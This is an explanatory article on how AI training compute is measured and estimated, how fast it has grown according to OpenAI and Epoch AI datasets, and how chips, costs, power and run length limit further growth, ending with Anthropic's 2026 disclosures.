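# The growth of AI training compute: how it is measured, what limits it and how it is used in forecasts

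## What training compute is and how it is estimated

Training compute is the total number of additions and multiplications performed in the training run that produces a finished AI model. Most current models are neural networks, which use millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, to turn an input, such as a passage of text, into an output. During a training run, computers show the network examples, measure how far its outputs are from the correct ones, and adjust the parameters to reduce the difference. Nearly all of this work consists of additions and multiplications.

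Researchers track training compute because it is easier to measure than data or algorithmic ideas. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) called it the "most readily quantified factor" in the field's progress. Larger training runs have also tended to produce better models, and forecasters describe this pattern with formulas called scaling laws.

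Training compute is relatively easy to count, but the figures can be hard to find. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Union's Joint Research Centre, described the reporting of training compute as unusual among developers. Outsiders therefore have to estimate many of the figures.

### Units

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition or multiplication. FLOP/s measures speed in operations per second. An H100, a chip that Nvidia makes for AI data centers, peaks at close to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s when it works with 16-bit numbers. A machine that ran at exactly 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a day would perform 10¹⁵ × 86,400 = 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, a quantity called a petaflop/s-day. Like a kilowatt-hour, a petaflop/s-day is a rate multiplied by a time, so it measures a total amount.

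Compute figures depend on two conventions for counting operations. Chips can multiply two numbers and add the result to a third in a single instruction. Most researchers count this as two FLOP, but some software counts it as one, which halves the total. Researchers also usually count every operation equally, whatever the precision of the numbers. An H100 runs about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so a developer that switches to 8-bit numbers can report more FLOP from the same chips in the same time.

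### Counting operations and counting chip time

The appendix to OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) describes two methods of estimating training compute that are still standard. The analysis estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months.

One method counts the operations in the model itself. A network processes an example in a forward pass, which produces the output, and then a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change. The backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward pass. As Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains, each layer has to compute two things on the way back, the effect of its parameters on the error and the effect of its inputs, and each takes about as much work as the forward pass did. (Epoch AI is a research group that maintains a large database of AI models.) The whole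 cycle therefore costs three forward passes:

Training compute = FLOP per forward pass × 3 × number of examples × number of times through the data

The other method ignores the model and looks at the hardware:

Training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × training time in seconds × utilization

Utilization is the share of the peak speed that the chips achieve. It falls well short of 100% because chips wait for data from memory or other chips.

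Both methods give similar estimates of the training compute for AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. Its developers trained it on 1.2 million images, going through the set 90 times, and a forward pass on one image takes about 0.75 billion multiply-adds. Counting operations gives 1.2 × 10⁶ × 90 × 0.75 × 10⁹ × 2 × 3, or nearly 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. OpenAI published this estimate as 0.0054 petaflop/s-days, although the rounded factors in its post multiply to 0.0056. For the hardware method, the inputs are the training time, which the developers reported as "between five and six days" on two GTX 580 graphics chips, and each chip's peak of 1.58 × 10¹² FLOP/s. Assuming 5.5 days and 33% utilization, this method also gives about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or roughly 0.0058 petaflop/s-days.

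OpenAI worked several other systems both ways:

| System | Counting operations (petaflop/s-days) | Chip time (petaflop/s-days) |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.0054 | 0.0058 |
| Seq2Seq (translation) | 0.085 | 0.093 |
| VGG (images) | 0.098 | 0.12 |
| Deep Speech 2 (speech) | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Neural Architecture Search | 22 | 31 |

The largest gap in the table is a factor of 1.4. Epoch AI found gaps of no more than a factor of 1.7 in a similar comparison, and Erben and colleagues put the maximum at about 2. These checks are only possible for models whose developers disclosed a lot of information, so they give little evidence of how large the gaps are for other models.

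OpenAI aimed for its overall estimates to be right within a factor of 2 to 3, and warned that the hardware method alone "can easily be off by a factor of 2". For systems older than 2012, it aimed only for the right order of magnitude. The weak point of the hardware method is the utilization figure. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the rulebook for its database, gives 30–50% as typical of large runs, while Erben and colleagues give 20–60% for language models. Reported values for individual models range from 25% for GPT-3 to 56.5% for Google's LaMDA, so assuming 33% would have overstated GPT-3's training compute by about a third and understated LaMDA's by a factor of 1.7.

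Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it has the information. Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware method to regulators because it does not require a company to reveal its model's design or the size of its dataset. The hardware method also captures unusual procedures that a simple count of training examples would miss, such as the many forward passes that AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program, ran to evaluate each position.

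### The rule for language models

For language models, counting operations reduces to a short formula. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derived it for the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. Such a model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the forward pass each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N FLOP. The backward pass adds 4N. Over D training tokens the total is

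C ≈ 6ND

The formula leaves out some of the compute used by attention, the mechanism that relates each token to earlier ones. This omitted compute grows with the length of the text. In Kaplan and colleagues' standard design, it equals n/(12d) times the 2N term, where n is the number of tokens the model processes at once and d is the width of its internal representation. It is negligible for a wide model on short texts, but not on very long ones.

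GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, has about 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The rule gives 6 × 175 × 10⁹ × 300 × 10⁹ ≈ 3 × 10²³ FLOP. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, or 3,640 petaflop/s-days, calculated the same way. The calculation leaves out attention on the ground that it typically makes up less than 10% of the total for models of this kind. Leaving it out is reasonable even for a much later model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Erben and colleagues found that the simple rule gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for that model and a detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10²⁵, a difference of about 6%.

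N must be the number of parameters active for each token. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of their subnetworks, so using the full parameter count would overstate their compute several times over. Parameter counts alone are also a poor guide to compute because it depends on the number of training tokens as well. The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) includes a language model with 600 million parameters that was trained on 36 trillion tokens. Its training compute comes to 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, which is two-fifths of GPT-3's, although it has about one three-hundredth of the parameters.

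### When developers disclose little

Many developers of leading models do not publish the number of parameters (N), the number of training tokens (D) or the number of chips they used. In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 33 models that it believed had taken at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train. It rated its estimates for nine of them as high-precision and gave no figure for eight others.

Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet is a typical example of a model whose training compute is hard to estimate. After the newsletter One Useful Thing described it as one of a new, larger generation of models, Anthropic contacted the newsletter's author to say that the model had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train and did not count as a 10²⁶ FLOP model. Epoch AI used that cost to estimate the training compute at 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a range from 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶.

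The range is so wide because reasonable inputs can give very different results. Suppose the run cost $30 million and used H100s rented at $2 an hour. That buys 15 million chip-hours, which at 40% utilization yield 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. With $20 million, $3 an hour and 30% utilization, the estimate falls to 0.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. With $50 million, $1.50 an hour and 50% utilization, it rises to 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Using 8-bit arithmetic could double the result.

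If a model's training compute is undisclosed, it can also be estimated from the model's scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models with known compute, and finds the compute that corresponds to the model's score. The estimate is the median across benchmarks. When Epoch AI tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the average error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2, for instance, was 4.6 times too high.

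Estimates for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 suggest that the benchmark method can also underestimate training compute. The method gave 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. In separate work on OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimated that the model was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. Even the low ends of both ranges give 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, assuming 30% utilization.

An estimate based on test scores also cannot serve as evidence that compute raises test scores, and Epoch AI tells users of its database to exclude such estimates from that kind of analysis. The method does not work for reasoning models, because they use extra compute while answering and so score higher than their training compute alone would suggest.

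Epoch AI gives each training compute estimate in its database one of three grades, which it treats as 90% intervals. "Confident" means within a factor of 3, "likely" within a factor of 10 and "speculative" within a factor of about 31. An estimate can be "confident" even when utilization is a guess, if the developer reported the other inputs. Developers can estimate their own training compute much more accurately, and the European Commission expects companies that report it under the EU's AI Act to be accurate to within 30%.

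### From doubling times to yearly growth

Some studies express growth as a doubling time and others as a multiple per year. If compute doubles every T months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/T) in a year. In 2018, OpenAI estimated a doubling time of 3.4 months. Sevilla and colleagues found 5.7 months for ordinary models and 9.9 months for a group of exceptionally large ones. The November 2026 update of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gives 5.2 months for the largest language models since 2020.

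| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.4 months | 11.5× | about 205,000× |
| 5.2 months | 5× | about 3,000× |
| 5.7 months | 4.3× | about 1,500× |
| 9.9 months | 2.3× | about 67× |

Differences of a few months look small and are not, as the last column makes plain.

Errors in individual compute estimates distort a growth rate only when they differ between early and late models. If every figure in a dataset were twice the true value, the growth rate would not change. But if two models were released five years apart, with true growth of 5× a year between them, an error of a factor of 3 in the later estimate would shift the measured rate to about 4× or 6.2× a year. If they were released only a year apart, the same error would shift it to about 1.7× or 15×. Claims about a recent speed-up or slowdown are therefore much less reliable than claims about a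 long trend, especially since developers often disclose the least about their newest models.

### What the measure leaves out

Training compute covers a single training run, which is only part of the computing a developer does. Epoch AI estimated from press reports that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and another $1.8 billion on running its models for users. The largest final training run of the period, for GPT-4.5, cost about $1.2 billion at the high end of Epoch AI's figures for the number of chips, days of training and price. Most of the $5 billion must therefore have gone to experiments, abandoned attempts and unreleased models.

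What counts as part of the final training run is partly a matter of choice. Epoch AI records fine-tuning separately from a model's main training compute. The European Commission includes fine-tuning and the compute used to generate private synthetic data, which is training text written by another model. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, all 100 count. Exploratory research and safety tests do not count. Two careful people could therefore report different totals for the same model, and the gap will widen as developers shift effort from text prediction to later stages of training.

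The number also does not measure how well a developer used the operations. A better algorithm or cleaner data can produce a stronger model from the same FLOP. Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one, complicates the count. Under the Commission's rules, the compute that trained the large model does not count toward the small model's total, even though the small model could not have learned what it did without that compute.

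## What datasets of AI models show about growth

The 3.4-month doubling time that OpenAI published in 2018 came from only 15 AI systems. Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez picked well-known systems that had used a lot of compute for their time and whose developers had disclosed enough to estimate it. They plotted compute against date on a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth appears as a straight line, and fitted a line. Compute rose more than 300,000-fold between AlexNet in 2012 and AlphaGo Zero in 2017. It would have risen 7-fold if it had doubled every two years, as in Moore's law.

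In 2019 OpenAI added data from ten older papers, going back to 1959. Before 2012, compute doubled about every two years, and the booms and busts in AI funding had little effect on that rate.

Two years later the fast trend seemed to have ended. Alex Lyzhov added seven newer models to OpenAI's data and found that GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, had taken only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. According to Sevilla and colleagues, Lyzhov argued that growth had stalled, with a doubling time of more than two years between 2018 and 2020. Growth picked up again with GPT-4, which came out less than three years after GPT-3 and took roughly 70 times as much compute.

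### One trend or two

Sevilla and colleagues assembled a much larger dataset of 123 systems from 1952 to 2022. To qualify, a system had to learn from data, come with experimental results and advance the state of the art. It also had to be notable, for example because its paper had more than 1,000 citations. Papers from 2020 onward were too recent to have collected many citations, so the researchers used their own judgment to choose among them.

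They fitted straight lines, as OpenAI had done. To estimate the uncertainty in the slopes, they repeated each fit on 1,000 random resamples of the data, multiplying each compute figure by a random factor between ½ and 2.

| Models | Period | Number of models | Doubling time (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1952–2010 | 19 | 21.3 months (17.0–29.3) |
| Regular-scale | 2010–2022 | 72 | 5.7 months (4.3–9.0) |
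| Large-scale | late 2015–2022 | 16 | 9.9 months (7.7–17.1) |

The speed-up around 2010 is the best supported of these results. The confidence intervals for the growth rate before and after it are far apart, and starting the modern period in 2012 instead of 2010 barely changes the slope. The large-scale group is less certain. It begins with AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program of 2015, and its models used about a hundred times as much compute as the regular models. The group has so few models that its slower growth could be noise.

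Sevilla and colleagues' estimate differs from OpenAI's mostly because it covers a longer period, and only slightly because it uses a different choice of systems. When they kept only the 31 models in the same dataset from AlexNet to AlphaZero, a game-playing program of December 2017, they got a doubling time of 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's 3.4. Adding the models up to early 2022 lengthens the doubling time to 5.7 months.

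Fitted alone, the 62 models after AlphaZero have a doubling time of 4.5 months. The full period shows slower growth than either of its parts because the two fitted lines do not meet. The line for 2012–2017 ends at about 10²¹ FLOP, and the line for the following years starts at about 5 × 10¹⁹, 20 times lower. A few very large projects at the end of the earlier period had raised its line, and without the large-scale models the drop is only a factor of 5.

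Sevilla and colleagues considered whether the data showed a single trend that slowed after 2017 or a separate trend of very large models that split off in late 2015. They preferred the second interpretation, partly because a single trend had failed to predict growth after 2017. They also thought that companies had begun to fund a few flagship projects on a larger scale. They cited an estimate that AlphaGo Zero cost $35 million, compared with about $4.6 million for GPT-3, which came out three years later.

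They wrote that "we are not confident in the distinction between large-scale and regular-scale models". They had first picked out the large-scale models by eye and then chosen a statistical cut-off that reproduced their choice. They said that 13 systems, including the image generator DALL-E and the game-playing OpenAI Five, could reasonably go in either group. Looser cut-offs enlarged the large-scale group from 20 models to 32 and lengthened its doubling time only from 10.3 to 11.6 months. The growth rate is therefore not very sensitive to the choice of cut-off, but that is not evidence that there are two kinds of model.

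### The AlphaGo problem

Much of the difficulty in estimating the trend comes from AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind trained in 2017 with far more compute than anyone had used before. They steepen a trend that ends with them, as OpenAI's did, and flatten one that starts with them, as Lyzhov's did. Excluding them from the record-setting models of 2016–2022 raised the share of variation explained by the fitted line from 66% to 93%.

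Extending the 2018 trend to July 2025 gives a figure about 100,000 times higher than Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, which xAI released that month. AlphaGo Zero, published in October 2017, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. At one doubling every 3.4 months, compute would have doubled about 27 times over the next 93 months, reaching roughly 5 × 10³¹ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Amodei and Hernandez thought the trend could continue for several more years and warned that cost would eventually limit it, but they did not forecast that it would last until 2025.

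Estimates of growth in training compute depend heavily on the starting model, even over many years. Compute grew by an average of 2.6× a year from AlphaGo Zero to Grok 4, but by 4.2× a year from GPT-3 to Grok 4. GPT-3 used about as much compute as AlphaGo Zero but appeared later, in 2020, so a similar increase is spread over fewer years.

### What counts as the frontier

In 2024 Epoch AI repeated the 2022 analysis with 333 compute estimates for models released since 2010, up from 98. Training compute for all notable models had grown 4.1× a year (90% interval 3.7× to 4.6×), close to the earlier result. For models released after February 2022 alone, the estimate was 4.4× a year, but the interval ran from 1.5× to 11.8×, so two years of data were too little to detect even a large change in the trend.

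The largest models matter most for forecasts, and their growth rate depends on which models count as the largest. The 2022 study classed a model as large-scale if its compute was far enough above the average for its time. Epoch AI switched to a simpler rule that counts a model as frontier if it ranked among the ten largest when it came out.

| Models counted as frontier | Period | Growth per year (90% interval) |
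|---|---|---|
| Ten largest at release | 2010–May 2024 | 5.3× (4.9–5.7) |
| Above the 2022 cut-off | 2010–May 2024 | 3.7× (3.4–4.0) |
| Ten largest, without AlphaGo Master and Zero | about 2018–May 2024 | 4.2× (3.6–4.9) |
| Ten largest, with AlphaGo Master and Zero | about 2018–May 2024 | 3.3× (2.8–4.1) |
| Ten largest language models | mid-2020–May 2024 | 5.0× (3.1–7.3) |

The intervals for the two rules do not overlap, although both rows cover the same years and draw on the same database. Over five years, growth of 5.3× a year compounds to about 4,200×, and growth of 3.7× a year to about 700×. The number of models included matters far less than the choice of rule. Epoch AI found growth of between 5.15× and 5.44× a year for any group from the top 5 to the top 20.

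The table also shows a slowdown around 2018. Epoch AI found strong evidence that frontier growth had slowed at some point in the decade, but the date and size of the change depended on how it fitted the data. If the fitted line can jump as well as bend, growth after 2018 comes out at 4.8× without the two AlphaGo systems, instead of 4.2×. Growth may have been faster before 2018 because developers were catching up with what existing hardware allowed, but Epoch AI had little confidence in this explanation.

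Epoch AI left out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero because their training was unusual. They learned through intensive reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and reward, and most of their compute went into simulating games to generate training data. That was a good reason in 2024, but it is weaker now that developers of language models also use a lot of compute for reinforcement learning.

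The training compute of notable language models grew 9.5× a year between June 2017 and May 2024, almost twice as fast as that of frontier models as a whole. Much of this growth was catching up, because language models started small. By about mid-2020 the largest ones used as much training compute as any other AI model, and growth among the top ten language models then slowed to about 5× a year.

### Checking the trend against later models

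Epoch AI summarized its results as growth of 4–5× a year and checked whether that rate could reproduce the training compute of known models. Growth at that rate from GPT-3 in May 2020 gives 1–3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, and Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is 2 × 10²⁵. For December 2023, the date of Google's Gemini Ultra, the same calculation gives 4–8 × 10²⁵, and Epoch AI's estimate for that model is 5 × 10²⁵.

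The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because the data behind the 4–5× figure included both models. Epoch AI also ran a fairer test using only models released before GPT-3. In that data, training compute grew 3.2× a year for notable models and 6.9× for frontier models. Extrapolating these rates to Gemini Ultra's date gives a range of about 2 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which includes the model's compute but spans a factor of about 15.

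Grok 4 is a better test of the 2024 trend, since it came out a year after the study. Increasing GPT-3's training compute by 4–5× a year gives between 4 × 10²⁶ and 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP for July 2025, and Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, falls inside that range.

The following year and a half is harder to reconcile with it. In its November 2026 dashboard, Epoch AI still put growth since 2020 at 5× a year, now measured on the five largest language models, and the total increase at about 10,000-fold. Growth of 5× a year would produce that increase in 5.7 years, so the trend seems to run only to late 2025 or early 2026.

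The largest known training run has barely grown since early 2025. Epoch AI estimated that Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, used 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This implies growth of 4.7× a year since GPT-3, in line with the trend. Grok 4, released five months later, used only slightly more. Epoch AI's summary of its findings, which links to polling data from July 2026, still lists Grok 4 as the largest known run. At 5× a year, the record would have risen about 19-fold between February 2025 and December 2026. If Grok 4 still holds the record, average growth since GPT-3 has fallen to 3.1× a year.

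OpenAI's models show the same pause. Each new GPT generation had taken roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before, which would have put GPT-5 at about 10²⁷ FLOP. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article that draws heavily on Epoch AI's work, GPT-5 instead took less compute for pretraining than GPT-4.5 had taken a few months earlier. (Pretraining is the first and traditionally the largest stage, in which a model learns to predict text.)

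The size of the drop is unclear because estimates of GPT-4.5's training compute differ widely. *How to Update If Pre-Training is Dead* assumes that 100,000 H100s ran for three months at 40% utilization and estimates 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, nearly five times Epoch AI's benchmark-based estimate.

Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that he did not expect a new pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP until 2027. That would be about one doubling from Grok 3 in roughly two years. Growth of 5× a year would produce more than four doublings in the same period.

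A trend line fitted to the largest models is slow to reflect such a pause, because a model enters the top five only if it is larger than most earlier models. When companies release smaller models, as OpenAI did with GPT-5, those models may never enter the calculation. A year without large training runs therefore leaves a gap in the data but hardly lowers the slope. The trend could also understate growth, because developers keep some compute figures secret. Epoch AI had no figure for several leading models of 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a developer may have surpassed Grok 4 without disclosing it. The 5× figure describes growth from 2020 to early 2025 well, but it is weak evidence about growth since then.

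### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote on X that people tend to overestimate the compute used to train the company's models. In a rare direct disclosure, he said that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier of capabilities, each took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and many took considerably less. backslashN (2026) pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, that this figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining.

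The word "most" allows exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes his own estimates of training compute, noted in a reply to backslashN that the statement is consistent with higher totals for Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's largest models. The statement also does not cover models that the company has kept internal.

Epoch AI's estimate for Claude Opus 4 now looks high. It put the model at 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, with a likely range from 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶, and graded the figure "speculative". It reasoned that Opus 4 was almost certainly a larger training run than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and might be comparable to GPT-4.5 or Grok 3. McCandlish's statement about 2026 does not cover Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025. But if most Claude models a year later stayed under 10²⁶ FLOP, Opus 4 probably did too, which would still be within Epoch AI's range.

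Nesov had to make a larger correction. He had guessed that the later models in the Opus 4 series took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic, the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s. After McCandlish's post, he changed the guess to about 25,000 H100s using 16-bit arithmetic. Halving both the number of chips and their speed cuts the total to about a quarter, or 7.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Some models with smaller compute totals may depend on larger training runs. Nesov suggested that Anthropic may have partly distilled Opus 4.8 from a Mythos model. He assumed 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Fable 5 as a working assumption, and guessed that the model whose pretraining Anthropic has postponed to January 2027 would take about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If those guesses are right, no Claude model released so far has taken more compute than Grok 4.

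McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), published the same day, records how well Anthropic's models predict text. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on both disclosures, Kaplan thought a developer might be able to stay at the frontier of capabilities without using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in any single run. The developer would still need large amounts of compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

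Growth of 4–5× a year from GPT-3 would put the largest model of December 2026 at 3 × 10²⁷ to 1.1 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Most of the year's Claude models used at most about one twenty-fifth of that, yet some were among the most capable in the world. Other developers may need more compute. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish said Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, but acknowledged that it cannot see their figures.

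## What chips, costs, power and training time allow

Most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with far less compute than the long-run trend implies. Estimating how large a training run could have been helps show whether hard limits or developers' choices explain the gap.

The hardware formula gives the yearly growth in training compute as the product of the growth in the number of chips, speed per chip, utilization and training time. Epoch AI measured three of these four growth rates for models released since 2018 that were among the ten largest at release.

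| Factor | Growth per year (10th–90th percentile) | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69× (1.50–1.91) | about 40% |
| Training time | 1.53× (1.37–1.71) | about 33% |
| Speed per chip | 1.41× (1.36–1.48) | about 27% |

Each share is the factor's logarithm divided by the sum of the three logarithms. Epoch AI left out utilization because it had estimates for only 22 models, among which utilization rose about 1.1× a year. The three factors multiply to 3.6× a year, less than the 4.2× growth in training compute, because developers disclose different details for different models. Among models with all three figures, the product grew 4.3× a year, close to the growth in compute.

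### How long a run can last

Epoch AI found from 38 models that training time for the five largest language models has grown about 1.4× a year since 2020. That growth has an economic limit, because a developer that wants a model by a certain date must choose between starting early, which gives more months of computing, and waiting for better chips and algorithms. If technology improves at a continuous rate k, a run of L years delivers useful work in proportion to L × e^(−kL), which is greatest when L = 1/k. Epoch AI assumed that algorithms improve 3× a year and chip performance per dollar 1.35×. On those assumptions, k is the natural logarithm of 3 × 1.35, or 1.40, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

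The interval around this limit is wide, from 6.1 to 14.2 months, largely because algorithmic progress could be anywhere from 2× to 6× a year. Epoch AI expects frontier runs to reach the limit around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Exceeding the limit by a few months would lose little, since under the same formula a year-long run would deliver only about 6% less than an 8.6-month run.

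If training runs stopped getting longer, compute growth of 5× a year would fall to 5 ÷ 1.4, or about 3.6×, unless developers added chips faster. Over four years, the difference would compound to a factor of nearly 4.

Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in compute since 2018 to longer training runs, but about a fifth is the better figure for today's language models, based on the newer growth rates (ln 1.4 ÷ ln 5 = 0.21). The one-third figure comes from an older and broader sample, in which training time grew faster and total compute grew more slowly. That sample gives 0.30 (ln 1.53 ÷ ln 4.2), or a third if total growth is taken as 3.6×, the product of the three factors, instead of 4.2×.

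### What a run costs

*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates costs for 41 models that ranked among the ten largest at release. It takes the purchase price of the chips, servers and networking, and assumes that this hardware loses about 28% of its value each year as better chips appear. The cost of a run is the value lost during the run, plus electricity. By this method, a 100-day run costs about 9% of the hardware's starting value. GPT-4's hardware cost about $800 million to buy, but the run cost $40 million.

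Cottier and colleagues estimated that training costs grew 2.4× a year from 2016 (90% interval 2.0× to 2.9×). Using cloud rental prices instead gave 2.5× a year, but made individual runs about twice as expensive. Leaving out Google's own chips, whose production cost they had to estimate, raised growth to about 3× a year. They also found that research staff accounted for 29–49% of the total development cost of four models, including GPT-4, and energy for only 2–6%.

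Extending the cost trend from GPT-4 gave a billion-dollar training run by the start of 2027, and about $310 million for July 2025, when Grok 4 came out. Renting H100s for Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would have cost about $700 million at $2 an hour and 40% utilization. Halving that to approximate an owner's costs gives $350 million, so the trend held up well through July 2025.

Epoch AI now estimates that training costs grow 3.5× a year. This is consistent with its other figures. If compute grows 5× a year and chip performance per dollar grows 1.49× a year, costs should grow about 3.4× a year (5 ÷ 1.49). The match is approximate because the compute trend starts in 2020 and the price trend in 2023.

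### Chips and who uses them

The compute used in training runs has grown much faster than the supply of chips. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, down from roughly 6× in 2023. Epoch AI found signs of a further slowdown, but they were not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Total capacity grew 2.6× in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

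The growth in sales is about what one would expect from the growth in spending. Capital spending by hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centers, has risen about 70% a year, or 1.7×. Multiplying that by the 1.49× gain in performance per dollar gives 2.5×.

A developer's computing capacity can grow faster than the world's supply only if the developer takes a larger share of that supply, as OpenAI has done. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had computing capacity equal to about 103,000 H100 chips at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.74 million at the end of 2025. Its capacity roughly quadrupled each year, while the world total tripled in 2025. By the end of that year, OpenAI was using 10–15% of the AI computing capacity in operation, and the five best-equipped developers together were probably using less than half,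 according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

The OpenAI estimate is fairly reliable, because the company disclosed its power capacity and its reported cloud spending gives nearly the same result. The Anthropic estimate, 1.19 million H100-equivalents, is less reliable. It is based mainly on a memo that OpenAI wrote for investors about its competitor, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). The memo put Anthropic's power capacity at about three-quarters of OpenAI's, although Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud computing in 2025.

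In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing 4× a year and OpenAI's 3×. Capacity can grow faster than spending when chips get cheaper per unit of performance, but rental prices rose by about 30% in early 2026, which reduced the capacity a given budget could rent.

Suppose a developer has 10% of the world's AI computing capacity, and its capacity grows 5× a year while the total grows 2.6×. Its share would grow by a factor of 5 ÷ 2.6, or 1.92, each year, and it would need every AI chip in the world after about 3.5 years. If it could get at most 40% of the total, it would reach that limit in just over two years. Without that limit, and growing 4× a year instead of 5×, it would need the whole supply after 5.3 years.

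After that, growth would depend on faster chip production. Epoch AI calculated that sustaining 4× annual growth would require capital spending to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. If performance per dollar improved 1.49× a year, spending would have to grow 2.7× a year and would pass $7 trillion in 2029, around 7% of today's world output. Hyperscalers have little spare cash for this. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that five of them were on track to have capital spending above their operating cash flow in the third quarter.

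### How much goes into final runs

Final training runs take only a small part of a developer's compute, as OpenAI's spending in 2024 showed, so the compute used for them could grow faster than the developer's total for a while. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and development (R&D) and serving users. According to press reports compiled by Epoch AI, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for R&D in 2025 and $2.7 billion on compute for serving users.

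A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, more compute than most Claude models of 2026 took, costs about $140 million at $2 per chip-hour and 40% utilization. Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, enough for about 70 such runs.

OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 could have produced about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days, using 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilization. A tenth of that capacity would have been enough for a run the size of Grok 4 in the same period. A shortage of chips therefore cannot by itself explain why the largest known run has hardly grown since early 2025. Developers used their chips for experiments, reinforcement learning and serving customers. Those uses compete with large runs, so strong customer demand can hold back training even when total capacity is growing quickly.

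### Power and data centers

The power draw of frontier training runs has grown 2.1× a year since 2010 (90% interval 1.9× to 2.2×), according to Epoch AI. GPT-4's run drew about 19 megawatts and Grok 3's about 110. Power has grown about half as fast as compute because each operation now takes less energy and runs last longer. Over ten years, chips became 12 times more energy-efficient, lower-precision arithmetic contributed a factor of 8, and runs became four times as long.

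In a joint study with the Electric Power Research Institute, Epoch AI forecast that the largest runs of 2030 will draw 4–16 gigawatts. Extending the 2.1× trend from Grok 3 gives about 6.5 gigawatts by mid-2030. The largest data centers of 2026 are close to one gigawatt.

The largest known site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has a capacity of 1.5 million H100-equivalents. At 40% utilization and with 16-bit arithmetic, it could complete a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, twice the size of Grok 4, in about 19 days. A run of 3 × 10²⁷ to 1.1 × 10²⁸ FLOP, the size the long-run trend implies for December 2026, would take two to seven months. The trend was therefore still physically possible in 2026, at least for a developer willing to use a whole site of this size for one model.

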